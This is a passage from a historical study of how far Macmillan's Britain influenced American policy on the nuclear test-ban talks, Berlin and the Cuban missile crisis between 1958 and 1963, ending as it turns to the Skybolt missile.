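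Holmes thinks Britain gave up too much for the agreement. He argues that it restored the relationship on unequal terms and completely ended the British pursuit of an independent deterrent. There is some support for this, because Aldermaston adapted the first British weapon to come out of the exchanges from an American design, the Mark 28. From then on it made little sense for British scientists to develop alone what they could get from the Americans, and each warhead designed with American help increased Britain's dependence. But "completely" goes too far, because Britain went on building its own warheads and a prime minister could still order their use. Macmillan also had not yet given up any policy for the sake of the exchanges. In 1958 he had held out against a test suspension that Eisenhower increasingly wanted, and he could do so because he did not yet have the secrets to lose.

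## 1958–1963: Britain in the nuclear test-ban talks

Once Macmillan had the American nuclear secrets, he persistently pressed two presidents for a treaty to end nuclear tests. Britain had finished its own test series, and he no longer had to hold out for a change in American law. On 31 October 1958, British, American and Soviet negotiators met in Geneva to draft a comprehensive ban on nuclear explosions. Nearly five years later, in Moscow, they settled for a partial ban that still allowed underground tests. If nuclear partnership ever gave Britain a say in American policy, it most likely did so in these talks.

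### Why seven inspections and not three

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground explosion mostly sends out a shock wave, which seismographs detect just as they detect an earthquake. Scientists could usually identify the source of a large shock from the readings, but they often could not tell a small explosion from a small earthquake without sending a team to the site.

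In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides designed a control system for a ban, with a worldwide network of seismic posts and on-site inspections. They expected it to detect underground explosions of five kilotons or more (one kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT) with 80 to 90 per cent confidence. The Americans then found from their latest underground tests that this confidence held only from 20 kilotons upwards, according to the *Summary of Print Volume III* of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published series of diplomatic papers. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* in the same series, James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told Macmillan at Camp David in March 1959 that about 1,500 earthquakes a year might now need checking, rather than the 20 to 100 the scientists had expected. He added that a cheat could in theory muffle an explosion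 to a tenth of its apparent size or less, though at great expense. Albert Latter, another American, had suggested doing this by firing the device inside a huge cavity, which people in the talks called the "big hole".

Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies and demanded a veto over each visit. The Americans refused because a government that had cheated would use its veto. Without a veto, the Soviet Union wanted a limit on the number of visits, and by early 1963 the dispute was over what that limit should be. The United States had started at about 20 a year and now asked for seven, while Khrushchev offered three.

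*Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* uses an estimate of 25 unidentified shocks a year of magnitude 4 or more in the Soviet Union. If inspectors chose among these at random and always recognised an explosion when they visited one, the American quota of seven inspections would give a 28 per cent chance of discovering a single secret test, and the Soviet quota of three would give a 12 per cent chance. A series of tests would be much harder to hide. If five of the 25 shocks were explosions and the rest earthquakes, seven inspections would catch at least one test about 84 per cent of the time, and three would do so about half the time.

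The difference over the number of inspections was real, but national survival hardly depended on it. Macmillan reported that many experts thought the smaller number was little more dangerous than the larger one. The obstacle was largely political. The Senate had to approve any treaty, and Kennedy had already come down a long way from 20 inspections. For Khrushchev, each additional inspection meant more foreigners on Soviet soil. The Soviet negotiators also wanted to fix the number first and settle the details later, while the Americans would not fix it until they knew how the inspections would work. Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, told Khrushchev that the two sides had reached an impasse.

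### Macmillan's quota

Macmillan brought the idea of an inspection quota to Khrushchev when he visited Moscow in February and March 1959. Khrushchev complained that there were some 2,000 earthquakes a year and that the Western plan would give inspectors an excuse to visit the site of any of them. Macmillan replied that nobody intended 2,000 inspections. He said the powers could set a ceiling and give each side a share, with no veto on inspections within the ceiling. Khrushchev called this an interesting idea.

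Eisenhower complained that the suggestion had encouraged the Russians to think the West was weakening on the veto. Macmillan politely denied this in a letter enclosed with *Note From Caccia to Herter*. At Camp David, Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, asked the Americans to accept a maximum of perhaps one inspection every week or fortnight. The *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* records that Eisenhower compared 25 inspections with 2,000 earthquakes and had "a great deal of doubt".

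In April, however, Christian Herter, the new US secretary of state, told his delegation to accept a comprehensive ban if the Soviet Union gave up the veto and agreed to an adequate number of inspections. A year later Eisenhower was talking about the inspection quota as settled except for the number. Waldegrave (1989), in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*, writes that Macmillan "took up" the proposal, so he may not have invented it. But he put it to Khrushchev before the Americans had agreed to it, and they adopted it despite their earlier doubts. This is good evidence of British influence, although Soviet interest must also have helped to persuade Washington.

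Macmillan had less success with the number of inspections, and he may even have made it harder to settle. In 1963 he told Kennedy that in Moscow he had "casually mentioned" figures from twelve inspections down to three, and that Khrushchev had treated this ever since as a British offer. But when he described the conversation to Eisenhower in March 1959, he mentioned no figures and said that Lloyd had left the number indefinite when Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, asked for one. If the later recollection is right, Khrushchev had some reason to think that the West would settle for three. Americans may also have given him that impression. In April 1963 the State Department told its ambassador to explain, if asked, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept two to four.

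Macmillan also helped to keep the conference going. When Eisenhower proposed a recess in March 1959, Macmillan asked that it start on 20 March, while he would still be visiting Washington, and that the negotiators announce when they would return. The conference recessed from 20 March until 13 April. At Camp David, Eisenhower then said the best course was to end the negotiations over the veto and stop atmospheric tests unilaterally. Lloyd replied that failure would look bad around the world, and Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, warned that India and others might take the matter to the United Nations. Eisenhower was inclined to agree that a further recess would be better. Because Herter had made much the same case as the British, it is hard to say which of them persuaded him.

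### The moratorium of March 1960

In February 1960 the Western powers proposed a ban that left out the tests they could not detect. It would cover all tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space as far out as they could be detected, and underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which Eisenhower took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, provided that both sides also suspended smaller underground tests for four or five years while scientists worked on detecting them.

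Another *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* shows that Eisenhower decided how to respond to this offer a few days before Macmillan arrived in Washington on 26 March. He told his advisers that he would prefer a moratorium of one year and would accept two. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that the Soviet Union could test secretly while the United States could not. Eisenhower said he would go ahead, and McCone said he believed it was a mistake. Eisenhower then mentioned Macmillan's coming visit and said he intended to tell him how far he would go. The visit is therefore a poor explanation for the decision, although Waldegrave, who was a Foreign Office minister when he wrote, says that Macmillan intervened strongly to stop Eisenhower from rejecting the offer and to secure a moratorium for a limited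 period.

The talks at Camp David on 28 March were therefore rather easy. Macmillan said that the American paper broadly matched British ideas. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Eisenhower admitted at the end that he was relieved, because he had feared that Macmillan was coming to sell him "the full Russian line".

Macmillan may have influenced Eisenhower even before arriving, since a president who expects an ally to object may adjust his policy in advance. Eisenhower had warned his advisers that a breakdown over this remaining point would cause "severe cracks and ruptures in the Western position", and Britain was the only ally negotiating alongside the United States in Geneva. But Eisenhower also had his own reasons. He wanted progress somewhere on disarmament, he thought the Soviet Union would run a great risk if it cheated, and the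 United States had already gone a year and a half without testing.

Macmillan's visible contribution was to the presentation. He proposed the joint declaration that he and Eisenhower issued on 29 March. *Supplementary Memorandum of Meeting* (Goodpaster, 1960) records that Macmillan argued that afternoon for keeping the moratorium out of the treaty. The West had always said it would sign nothing without effective inspection, and a moratorium in the treaty could not begin until ratification, in February 1961 at the earliest. None of this mattered for long, because the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, the Paris summit collapsed soon afterwards, and the negotiators made no further progress while Eisenhower was president.

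### An island in exchange for an initiative

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. By early November it had carried out about 50 explosions in the atmosphere, including one of nearly 60 megatons. Kennedy resumed American tests underground, and his advisers also wanted atmospheric tests, partly because they feared the Soviet Union was developing a missile that could shoot down other missiles. Macmillan thought the West should hold back and keep pressing for a treaty.

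Kennedy needed somewhere to test nuclear weapons. The United States had used the Marshall Islands before, but it administered them for the United Nations, and Time's *The Atom Test Quest* pointed out that an accident there would cause serious political trouble. Christmas Island, a large Pacific atoll under British control, had two good runways. Washington disputed Britain's claim to the island but still needed Britain's permission to test there.

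This gave Macmillan leverage, and American officials prepared their case carefully. In papers published by ICAAD, an advocacy organisation, one official warned that Macmillan and Lord Home, his foreign secretary, would have to be convinced that the tests were necessary. Before Macmillan met Kennedy at Bermuda on 21 December, the Americans took the two preliminary steps he had requested in November, sending a survey party to the island and reviewing their tentative programme with senior British technical officials. They were willing to agree the general purpose of the tests with Britain but meant to keep control of operations and of individual shots.

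At Bermuda the British experts doubted that anyone could build an effective anti-missile defence, but the Americans won the argument about testing. Two weeks later Macmillan sent the Cabinet's answer in *Letter from Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy, January 5*. He granted the use of the island on the assumptions that British scientists would be satisfied the programme was justified and that Kennedy would consult Britain fully before deciding to start. He also asked for a new approach to Khrushchev, beginning with a meeting of the nuclear powers' foreign ministers, and said the British public would not readily understand the tests without such an approach. Macmillan was using domestic pressure in the way Risse-Kappen describes.

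He weakened his position in the same letter by saying that Britain would feel "morally bound" to support the tests whether or not it lent the island. Kennedy still accepted the diplomatic half of the bargain. The two leaders sent joint letters to Khrushchev on 7 February 1962 and promised to take a personal interest in the disarmament conference about to open in Geneva. Home and Dean Rusk, by then secretary of state, went to the opening. In April the two governments issued a joint public appeal for a treaty, as Macmillan had proposed to Kennedy in March.

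Macmillan did not get the American tests delayed. On 24 February 1962 he suggested inviting Khrushchev to Washington at the end of April and announcing the test dates only if the meeting failed. Kennedy did not take this up. When he wrote to Macmillan about resuming tests, Macmillan replied on 28 February that it was "very short notice" (notes to *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*). That spring Macmillan still planned to say in public that the two governments had been in "the closest consultation about every step" since Bermuda (*Teletype Message From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy*, 1962). The tests began in late April.

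Britain did change American policy, since Kennedy coupled his tests with an offer he might not otherwise have made. Its leverage came mostly from owning an atoll that the United States wanted for the tests, and an ally without nuclear weapons could have struck the same bargain with the same territory. The nuclear exchanges probably contributed only by helping British experts question the American plans. The 1958 agreement allowed American officials to discuss a tentative test programme with these experts, who knew enough to challenge it and did so, but did not stop it.

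In August 1962 Britain and the United States presented two draft treaties in Geneva, a comprehensive test ban with inspections and a partial ban that needed none. The Soviet Union rejected both. Waldegrave thinks Macmillan's persistence "may well have been a factor" in the decision to offer them, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### The letter of 16 March 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle and offered three a year. By March 1963 the talks had stalled again, and Macmillan sent Kennedy a 13-page letter that was mostly a plea to take a political risk. He conceded that it was the Soviet Union's turn to move and that a rejected offer would hurt Kennedy more than it would hurt him. But he thought a treaty would end the contamination of the air, discourage countries such as Sweden, India and Israel from building bombs, and lead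 to a wider agreement against spreading nuclear weapons. He saw that agreement as the key to the German problem, because the Russians feared a German bomb.

He then listed ways to restart the negotiations. The West could propose five inspections at the Geneva talks. The three leaders could meet, with or without preparation. Or Kennedy could first send Khrushchev a personal message or an envoy, "such as Averell [Harriman, a senior State Department official] or even your brother Bobby", to find out whether he would settle for about five.

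In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy was cautious about approaching Khrushchev, who was busy with his quarrel with China and economic troubles at home. Kennedy suspected that an abrupt Western offer would only bring a refusal, and he did not want to meet Khrushchev just to settle the number of inspections. He disliked tying a test ban to an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons, "lest neither one be solved". He liked Macmillan's suggestion that unused inspections could be carried over from one year to the next, but eight non-aligned countries at Geneva were working on a similar plan, and he preferred to wait for theirs. On this point the eight were doing about as well as Britain, although they had no access to American nuclear secrets.

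After discussing a summit, however, Kennedy suggested that he and Macmillan write to Khrushchev together, and he enclosed a draft. They spent the next two weeks on the wording. Macmillan wanted the letter to hold out the prospect of a summit even if the negotiators remained deadlocked. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought that Macmillan's version had "a little more summitry than the original language". In *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy replaced the passage. He reminded Macmillan how badly the 1960 summit had gone. Macmillan accepted the change on 15 April. In the final letter, which the two ambassadors delivered on 24 April, the leaders offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow to talk to Khrushchev directly. After a further exchange of letters, Khrushchev accepted on 8 June.

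Of all the British interventions, Macmillan's letter to Kennedy has the best evidence behind it. Kennedy was inclined to wait, but within a month of receiving it he and Macmillan had signed a joint letter that led to the Moscow talks. An American *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* says the decision to negotiate "evidently" came from Kennedy's private exchanges with Khrushchev and Macmillan, and that few people in the government knew of it before he announced it on 10 June. Some of those who did not know would have objected. The Pentagon preferred an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, and one of its officials saw such an agreement as a way to avoid the comprehensive ban altogether.

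The same memorandum names Khrushchev as well as Macmillan, though, and Kennedy also dealt with Khrushchev directly. The two had exchanged letters about testing in December 1962. In April 1963 Kennedy separately offered to send a personal representative, and Khrushchev accepted on 30 April, more than five weeks before he accepted the joint proposal. An American envoy would therefore probably have gone to Moscow that summer even without the joint proposal, but he might have discussed a test ban less, since Khrushchev put that subject off until he replied to the joint letter.

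Macmillan also failed to change the American position on the points he cared about most. Kennedy never offered five inspections, never agreed to a summit on Macmillan's terms, and would not make the treaty depend on a wider agreement. Macmillan influenced how and when Kennedy approached Khrushchev, and perhaps whether he did so that spring, but not what Kennedy was willing to concede.

### Harriman and Hailsham in Moscow

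Kennedy visited Macmillan at his home in Sussex on 29 June to agree on their approach. Little is known of what they said, though Waldegrave thinks Macmillan probably encouraged Kennedy to keep trying for a comprehensive ban. Three days later, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This was close to what the West had proposed in August 1962, and American officials began to take the partial ban much more seriously.

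Harriman led the American team, and Lord Hailsham, the minister for science, led the British one. They met in London on 12 July, and after lunch Harriman spoke to Macmillan alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963) that Macmillan had agreed to instruct Hailsham to support the American position on any point of disagreement. He gave the American refusal to accept a moratorium on underground tests as an example. Harriman would raise China with Khrushchev alone, and Macmillan volunteered that it would be better to discuss Laos and Cuba without Hailsham too.

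At the delegations' meeting that morning, Hailsham had questioned the draft articles on withdrawal and on explosions for peaceful purposes, but dropped his questions when Harriman insisted on presenting the agreed text. He then acknowledged that his instructions were to accept whatever the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban. In *Telegram 233 from London, July 12*, Harriman called Hailsham's positions "erratic and subject to correction from staff".

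The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev refused all inspections, which ruled out a comprehensive ban, so the negotiators had to reconcile two drafts of a partial one. The Soviet draft required France to join before the treaty took effect. Harriman and Hailsham rejected this outright because President Charles de Gaulle opposed any ban. The Soviet side objected to two clauses in the Western draft, one allowing peaceful explosions and the other allowing a party to withdraw. Harriman gave up the clause on peaceful explosions in exchange for keeping the one on withdrawal.

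The negotiators bargained hard over the wording of the withdrawal clause, and Hailsham grew so alarmed at Harriman's stubbornness that he got Macmillan to telephone Kennedy. Waldegrave doubts that the call decided anything. Washington had already told Harriman to "sit tight" because the Senate would undoubtedly reject the Soviet wording, according to a *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Hailsham had a small success with the communiqué. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, and Washington found Hailsham's language on it "about right", as Harriman reported in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*. The negotiators agreed the treaty on 25 July, and nothing important in it seems to have depended on the British delegation.

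### Whose treaty was it?

Harold Evans, Macmillan's former press secretary, called the treaty "a true Macmillan achievement". By his account, Macmillan saw the opportunity in Russia, "coaxed and prodded the Americans", and took the initiative that led to the joint letter. Home and Hailsham also thought there would have been no treaty without Britain. All three men had a stake in the story, but Americans also credited Britain. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, found it remarkable how much influence the British had, given their modest forces. On the day he ratified the treaty, Kennedy wrote to Macmillan of the extent to which "your steadfastness of commitment and determined perseverance made this treaty possible". Kennedy's letter is weaker evidence than Seaborg's view, because presidents also write such letters to allies who have lost an argument, and Seaborg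 had no such reason to flatter anyone.

Historians who have worked through the files tend to claim less. Ashton credits Macmillan with a limited success. *The Search for a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Ashton, 2002) mainly examines the paradox that Macmillan fought hard for a British nuclear force while campaigning against the tests that such forces needed. One explanation is that he wanted votes from both sides, but Ashton finds this incomplete because Macmillan also worried about the arms race in private. In the letter about Christmas Island, he called its new stage "so fantastic and so retrograde, so sophisticated and so barbarous". John Walker's history of British weapons and the test ban from 1954 to 1973 refers to the same conflict in its subtitle, "Tensions and Contradictions".

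Kendrick Oliver is usually counted among the sceptics about Macmillan's influence over Kennedy. But *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* (Oliver, 1997) covers only the Kennedy years, and a verdict that starts with Kennedy's inauguration will tend to miss one of Macmillan's better claims to influence, the inspection quota of 1959. The quota was part of the proposed comprehensive ban, however, and the treaty of 1963 provided for no inspections at all. A *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* from March 1959, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, shows that Eisenhower already wanted a ban on atmospheric tests alone as a first step, before he had heard Macmillan out.

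Several other causes also pushed toward a test ban. In 1954 an American test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew died. Public anger over testing grew, and Eisenhower came to believe that it would eventually force the United States to stop atmospheric tests with or without a treaty. This anger explains fairly well why a partial ban succeeded where a comprehensive one failed, since fallout was the part of testing that voters could see and fear, but it does not explain why agreement came in 1963. The Cuban crisis better explains the timing, because it left Kennedy and Khrushchev anxious to improve relations, and they began exchanging letters on testing within two months of it.

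Kennedy also wanted the treaty himself. On 10 June he gave a speech on peace with the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev later told Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Kennedy told aides that winning over the Senate would be "almost in the nature of a miracle". *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis, traces how he campaigned for ratification that summer and won by an overwhelming majority. This effort makes it hard to believe that Macmillan had talked him into the treaty.

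Khrushchev's change of mind mattered most at the end of the talks. He had rejected the partial bans the West offered in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but he accepted one in July 1963. According to Real Time 1960s' *Harriman nuclear test ban received in Moscow with real rejoicing* (1963), Harriman told reporters it was "fairly plain" that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese communists that coexistence with the West could produce results. British ministers had no control over the Sino-Soviet quarrel.

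Hailsham believed Britain had been necessary, but he also wrote that there would have been no agreement if the two great powers had not basically wished for one. That judgement seems about right. Macmillan did have influence within that limit. American officials disagreed about a test ban for five years, and he consistently strengthened those who wanted one. His letter of March 1963 gave Kennedy arguments to use against his own opponents. This fits Risse-Kappen's account of allies who work with sympathetic officials in the other government, although in this case the official was usually the president.

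### Britain's seat and its price

Britain took part in the Geneva talks because it had tested nuclear weapons. In 1958 only three countries had done so, and all three were there. Britain had tested its first bomb in 1952, six years before the Mutual Defence Agreement. France tested its first in 1960 without comparable American help, and by 1963 Washington and London both wanted France in the treaty. Macmillan offered to find out what special arrangement would satisfy de Gaulle, but de Gaulle did not want France to join.

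Access to American designs mattered in a less direct way, by making it safe for Macmillan to ask for a ban now that his scientists could learn from them. His dependence on Washington for weapons may therefore have given him more to say about disarmament. His proposals also protected that supply. The non-proliferation agreement he wanted would have stopped nuclear powers from giving weapons or knowledge to non-nuclear countries, but Britain could have gone on receiving both because it already had the bomb.

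It is harder to show that access restrained Macmillan. In 1959, with the exchanges well under way, he proposed the quota to Khrushchev, which annoyed Eisenhower. In March 1963, before the two governments had signed the Polaris sales agreement, he wrote to Kennedy. He mentioned the agreement warmly at the start of the letter, then spent most of the next dozen pages asking Kennedy to do something he did not want to do. If Macmillan had feared losing the missiles, he might have waited until the agreement was signed.

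The instructions to Hailsham look more like deference. In March 1960 Macmillan had endorsed a moratorium on small underground tests, and in July 1963 he agreed that Hailsham would help to refuse one. This was subordination if he did it to protect the supply of Polaris, but there is no record that he did. There is a simpler reason. The Soviet Union had ended the last informal moratorium in 1961 with a huge series of tests, and Macmillan was now within reach of a treaty that Harriman could lose by arguing with his own side. Macmillan told Harriman that they should take a test ban on its own if they could get one, which was much less than he had asked for in March.

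## 1958–1963: Berlin, Cuba and the cancelled Skybolt missile

The test-ban talks moved slowly enough for Macmillan to spend weeks arguing with Kennedy over the wording of a letter. In the same years, the Berlin and Cuba crises could have led to nuclear war, and the American decision to cancel the Skybolt missile nearly ended Britain's nuclear force. Macmillan had far less time to make his case in these disputes, and over Cuba and Skybolt the Americans had decided what to do before he could make it.

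### Berlin

West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, and the American, British and French troops there depended on roads, railways and air corridors across East German territory. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to new arrangements for the city. If they did not, he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the routes. Macmillan wanted to negotiate early, preferably at a summit.

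In March 1959 Eisenhower would accept only a meeting of foreign ministers, with a summit to follow if they made progress, and they made very little. In September Khrushchev dropped his deadline when the two leaders met at Camp David. Eisenhower then agreed to a four-power summit, which collapsed in Paris the following May. Macmillan had kept the idea of a summit alive, but Khrushchev's concession does more to explain why Eisenhower accepted it.

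Khrushchev renewed the threat in 1961. That April and June, Lord Home, the foreign secretary, pressed Kennedy's officials to negotiate, according to Holt's *Lord Home and Anglo-American Relations, 1961-1963* (2005). Home told them that the West's claim to Berlin by right of conquest was "wearing thinner year by year". By December he was arguing that the West might have to compromise on recognising East Germany and on Germany's post-war border with Poland. The Americans came round to talks, and Home then worried that they were "almost too keen". He tried to slow them down because he feared that France and West Germany would unite against the talks and that this would harm Britain's application to join the European Economic Community (EEC).

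American policy therefore moved in the direction Britain wanted and then went further than the British, which suggests that Kennedy had his own reasons. However, Home and Macmillan thought American military plans to probe the access routes were provocative and might start a war by accident. In the summer of 1961 the British nevertheless decided to do nothing openly about these plans, in case Washington made them the scapegoat for a "weak" policy. Home even favoured limited conscription, partly to show Kennedy that Britain was as willing as other allies to take risks. This was deference, but Holt attributes it to a fear of American blame and does not connect it with nuclear supplies.

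West Germany had at least as much say over Berlin as Britain did. Home and Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had a joint plan for an international authority to run the access routes, and Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, successfully opposed it. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and no access to American weapon designs, but Adenauer's objections counted because the negotiations were about Germany.

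### When London learned about the missiles in Cuba

British ministers had little sympathy for American fears about Fidel Castro's Cuba. On 1 October 1962 Kennedy tried to persuade Home to join the American trade embargo, but Home did not agree. Macmillan had just instructed him that there was "no reason for us to help the Americans on Cuba" (Catterall 2014, *Modifying "a very dangerous message"*).

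American aircraft photographed the Soviet missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. He and a small group of advisers debated in secret whether to bomb the sites or blockade the island. Twigge and Scott report that senior British intelligence officials visiting Washington heard about the missiles on 19 October. On the 20th Kennedy chose a limited naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop further military shipments. That day U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, learned of the missiles from his military adviser. Macmillan received official word only late on the evening of 21 October.

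In a telegram to Macmillan, *Kennedy private message on Cuba* (Kennedy, 1962), the president said that American intelligence had identified six missile sites in Cuba and that two of them might be ready for use. He said he had made his first decision "on my own responsibility" for the sake of security and speed, and he promised constant contact from then on. The next morning the American ambassador, David Bruce, brought Macmillan the substance of the speech Kennedy would give that night. Kennedy sent Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, to brief de Gaulle in Paris.

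Home later wrote that neither Britain nor France was consulted, although the British "were informed as events unfolded". Through the intelligence partnership, a few British officials had learned the news two days before Macmillan did, but the partnership did not give him a say in the decision. He thought a blockade would take too long and lead nowhere. On 22 October he considered trying to talk Kennedy out of it, but decided he could not stop him.

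### Ormsby-Gore, the quarantine line and the photographs

David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, had been a friend of Kennedy's since before the war. His advice during the missile crisis may have steadied a president who could still have changed his mind, but it can't have been the source of the blockade policy. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October, and Twigge and Scott date his briefing of the ambassador to the following day. The Spectator's *How the British helped JFK navigate the Cuban Missile Crisis* makes a strong case for Ormsby-Gore's importance. It describes Kennedy laying out the choice between bombing and a blockade and agreeing when Ormsby-Gore recommended a blockade, but it implies that this happened soon after 16 October.

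The ambassador also suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Holt accepts that the ambassador gave this advice, but the distances are less certain. The line moved from 600 miles to 300 according to The Spectator, and from 800 to 500 according to Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*. The memoir is a weak source, since Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, ghost-wrote it and Catterall considers it misleading. If the president did move the line at his friend's suggestion, the ambassador influenced a detail that could have mattered a great deal. But his influence came from friendship and good sense, and a Canadian ambassador equally close to the president could have had it too.

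British officials clearly helped to get the aerial photographs out sooner, although it is uncertain who first thought of publishing them. The Spectator credits Ormsby-Gore and claims that nobody in the American government had thought of it, but Catterall found that more people were involved. Many British newspapers were sceptical of the American case, and Sir Patrick Dean, by now Britain's representative at the United Nations, believed the Americans had to release their evidence to win over neutral countries. On the evening of 23 October Chester Cooper, an American intelligence officer, gave the pictures out in London. Macmillan's private secretary, Philip de Zulueta, had prompted him, and Bruce supported him. The Pentagon authorised the release and then changed its mind. British television showed the photographs while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was still refusing them to American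 reporters.

### What Macmillan and Kennedy said on the telephone

Kennedy first telephoned Macmillan at 12.30 a.m. on 23 October, London time. He opened by saying that he had just finished his speech, although Macmillan's memoirs put the call an hour earlier, before the broadcast had begun. According to the British record, The National Archives' *Kennedy & Macmillan talk about Cuba* (1962), Macmillan asked how Kennedy saw "the way out", and whether he would occupy Cuba and be done with it or let the blockade drag on. Kennedy replied that he needed days to assemble an invasion force, and that an attack on Cuba would invite Khrushchev to move against Berlin. He was stopping only offensive weapons, because if he also stopped oil, Khrushchev could do the same to West Berlin.

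Macmillan then said that in his long experience "our weakness" had come from not acting with enough strength at the start. This hardly fits his admirers' description of him as a voice of caution. The American notes of the call, in JFK Library's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation Between President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan* (1962), also record Kennedy's promise not to invade until he had spoken to Macmillan again.

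On 24 October Kennedy asked Macmillan whether he should invade Cuba or hold off and treat the island as a kind of hostage for Berlin. Macmillan took a day to think about it, then advised against an invasion and proposed that United Nations inspectors make sure the missile sites were out of action. Kennedy consulted him fully, before making the decision, but it is doubtful that the advice influenced him, because he had already explained on the first night why he was reluctant to invade.

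They spoke again on 26 October, at about midnight in London. In the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's telephone call with British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan*, Kennedy mentioned unofficial hints that the Soviet Union might withdraw its missiles in return for a guarantee of Cuba's territory. Macmillan took up the idea and compared it to the old international guarantee of Belgium. He also suggested that U Thant take a team to Cuba to make sure the missiles could not be fired during talks. Kennedy repeated that he would speak to Macmillan before doing anything "of a drastic nature".

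### Macmillan's offer of the Thor missiles

In the same call Macmillan asked whether Britain could help Khrushchev save face by immobilising the 60 American Thor missiles in England during a conference. Kennedy said he would "put that into the machinery", but he did not want "too many dismantlings" and thought the Russians might then ask about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. He promised to tell Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, about the offer, but nothing came of it.

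Britain would have given up very little. Ministers had decided in July to retire Thor, which was expensive and unlikely to survive a Soviet first strike, and had announced the decision in August. Peter Thorneycroft, the defence minister, did not count Thor as part of Britain's independent deterrent. Twigge and Scott conclude that the missiles had almost no political significance in the crisis, although they outnumbered the Jupiters in Turkey by four to one.

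The crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles. Kennedy had publicly offered not to invade Cuba and had secretly promised to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey. Catterall shows that Kennedy had told his National Security Council on 20 October that he was willing to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy. He therefore did not need Macmillan to suggest it six days later, although The Spectator suggests that the final deal was essentially what Macmillan had proposed. Kennedy had promised to call Macmillan only about drastic action, so he could make a secret bargain without breaking that promise.

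Air Ministry records show that Bomber Command, which controlled both the Thor missiles and Britain's V-bombers, raised its alert at 1 p.m. on 27 October, the day after Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors. Its commander, Sir Kenneth Cross, recalled trying throughout the crisis to reach the Air Ministry and the American Strategic Air Command, but "there was no one at the end of the phone". One of his senior officers remembered the opposite. If Cross was right, the two air forces had coordinated their plans for nuclear war but were not in contact during the week they were most likely to need them. The public learned of the alert only later. Hansard (1963) records that Labour MPs asked Macmillan in February 1963 why he had not told them.

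### Did British advice change American policy over Cuba?

The historian H. G. Nicholas claimed that Britain was "not merely consulted" but closely involved in managing the crisis. Christopher Sandford's book *Harold and Jack* goes further and includes a chapter on Kennedy and Macmillan called "The Men Who Saved the World". *JFK's Special Relationship*, a sceptical review in The American Conservative, uses Sandford's own evidence to dispute his view. Its strongest evidence comes from Ormsby-Gore, who had every reason to claim more influence but could not think of anything said from London that had changed American action, and thought "it was chiefly reassurance to JFK". Ashton reached the same conclusion from the files, and the dates of the blockade decision and the Jupiter offer support it.

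The evidence for smaller British successes is stronger. British officials helped to get the photographs of the missile sites published, and Ormsby-Gore may have persuaded Kennedy to move the quarantine line. Holt also credits Britain with helping to keep American forces in Europe off the heightened alert that Washington ordered elsewhere. An alert in Europe could have alarmed Moscow. These efforts affected how Kennedy managed the crisis, but he chose the blockade and the terms of the settlement without British help.

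British doubts mostly stayed private. Home thought the blockade's legality was dubious and wanted changes to the American draft resolution at the United Nations, but he authorised Dean to vote for it even if the Americans rejected them all. On 24 October Home suggested an international conference to Ormsby-Gore, who declined to put it to the Americans because he could guess their reaction. This example is valuable because diplomats seldom leave evidence of what they chose not to say. It does not show that anyone kept quiet to protect the missile supply, since the risk of war within days gave an ally other good reasons not to argue.

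Ministers were bolder on trade with Cuba, where there was less danger. In September 1963, five months after Britain signed the Polaris sales agreement, the Cabinet backed credit for a sale of British buses to Castro despite Foreign Office protests. But that year ministers agreed to stop exporting strategic goods to Cuba, after the Foreign Office warned that refusing might cost Britain £2 million in military aid. Dependence on American help seems to have affected that decision, though the sum was small and the aid was separate from the nuclear agreements.

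### Why Britain relied on Skybolt

Skybolt was an American ballistic missile designed to be launched from a bomber hundreds of miles from its target, so that the bomber would not have to fly through the air defences there. Britain wanted it for its V-bombers, which improving Soviet defences would soon make obsolete.

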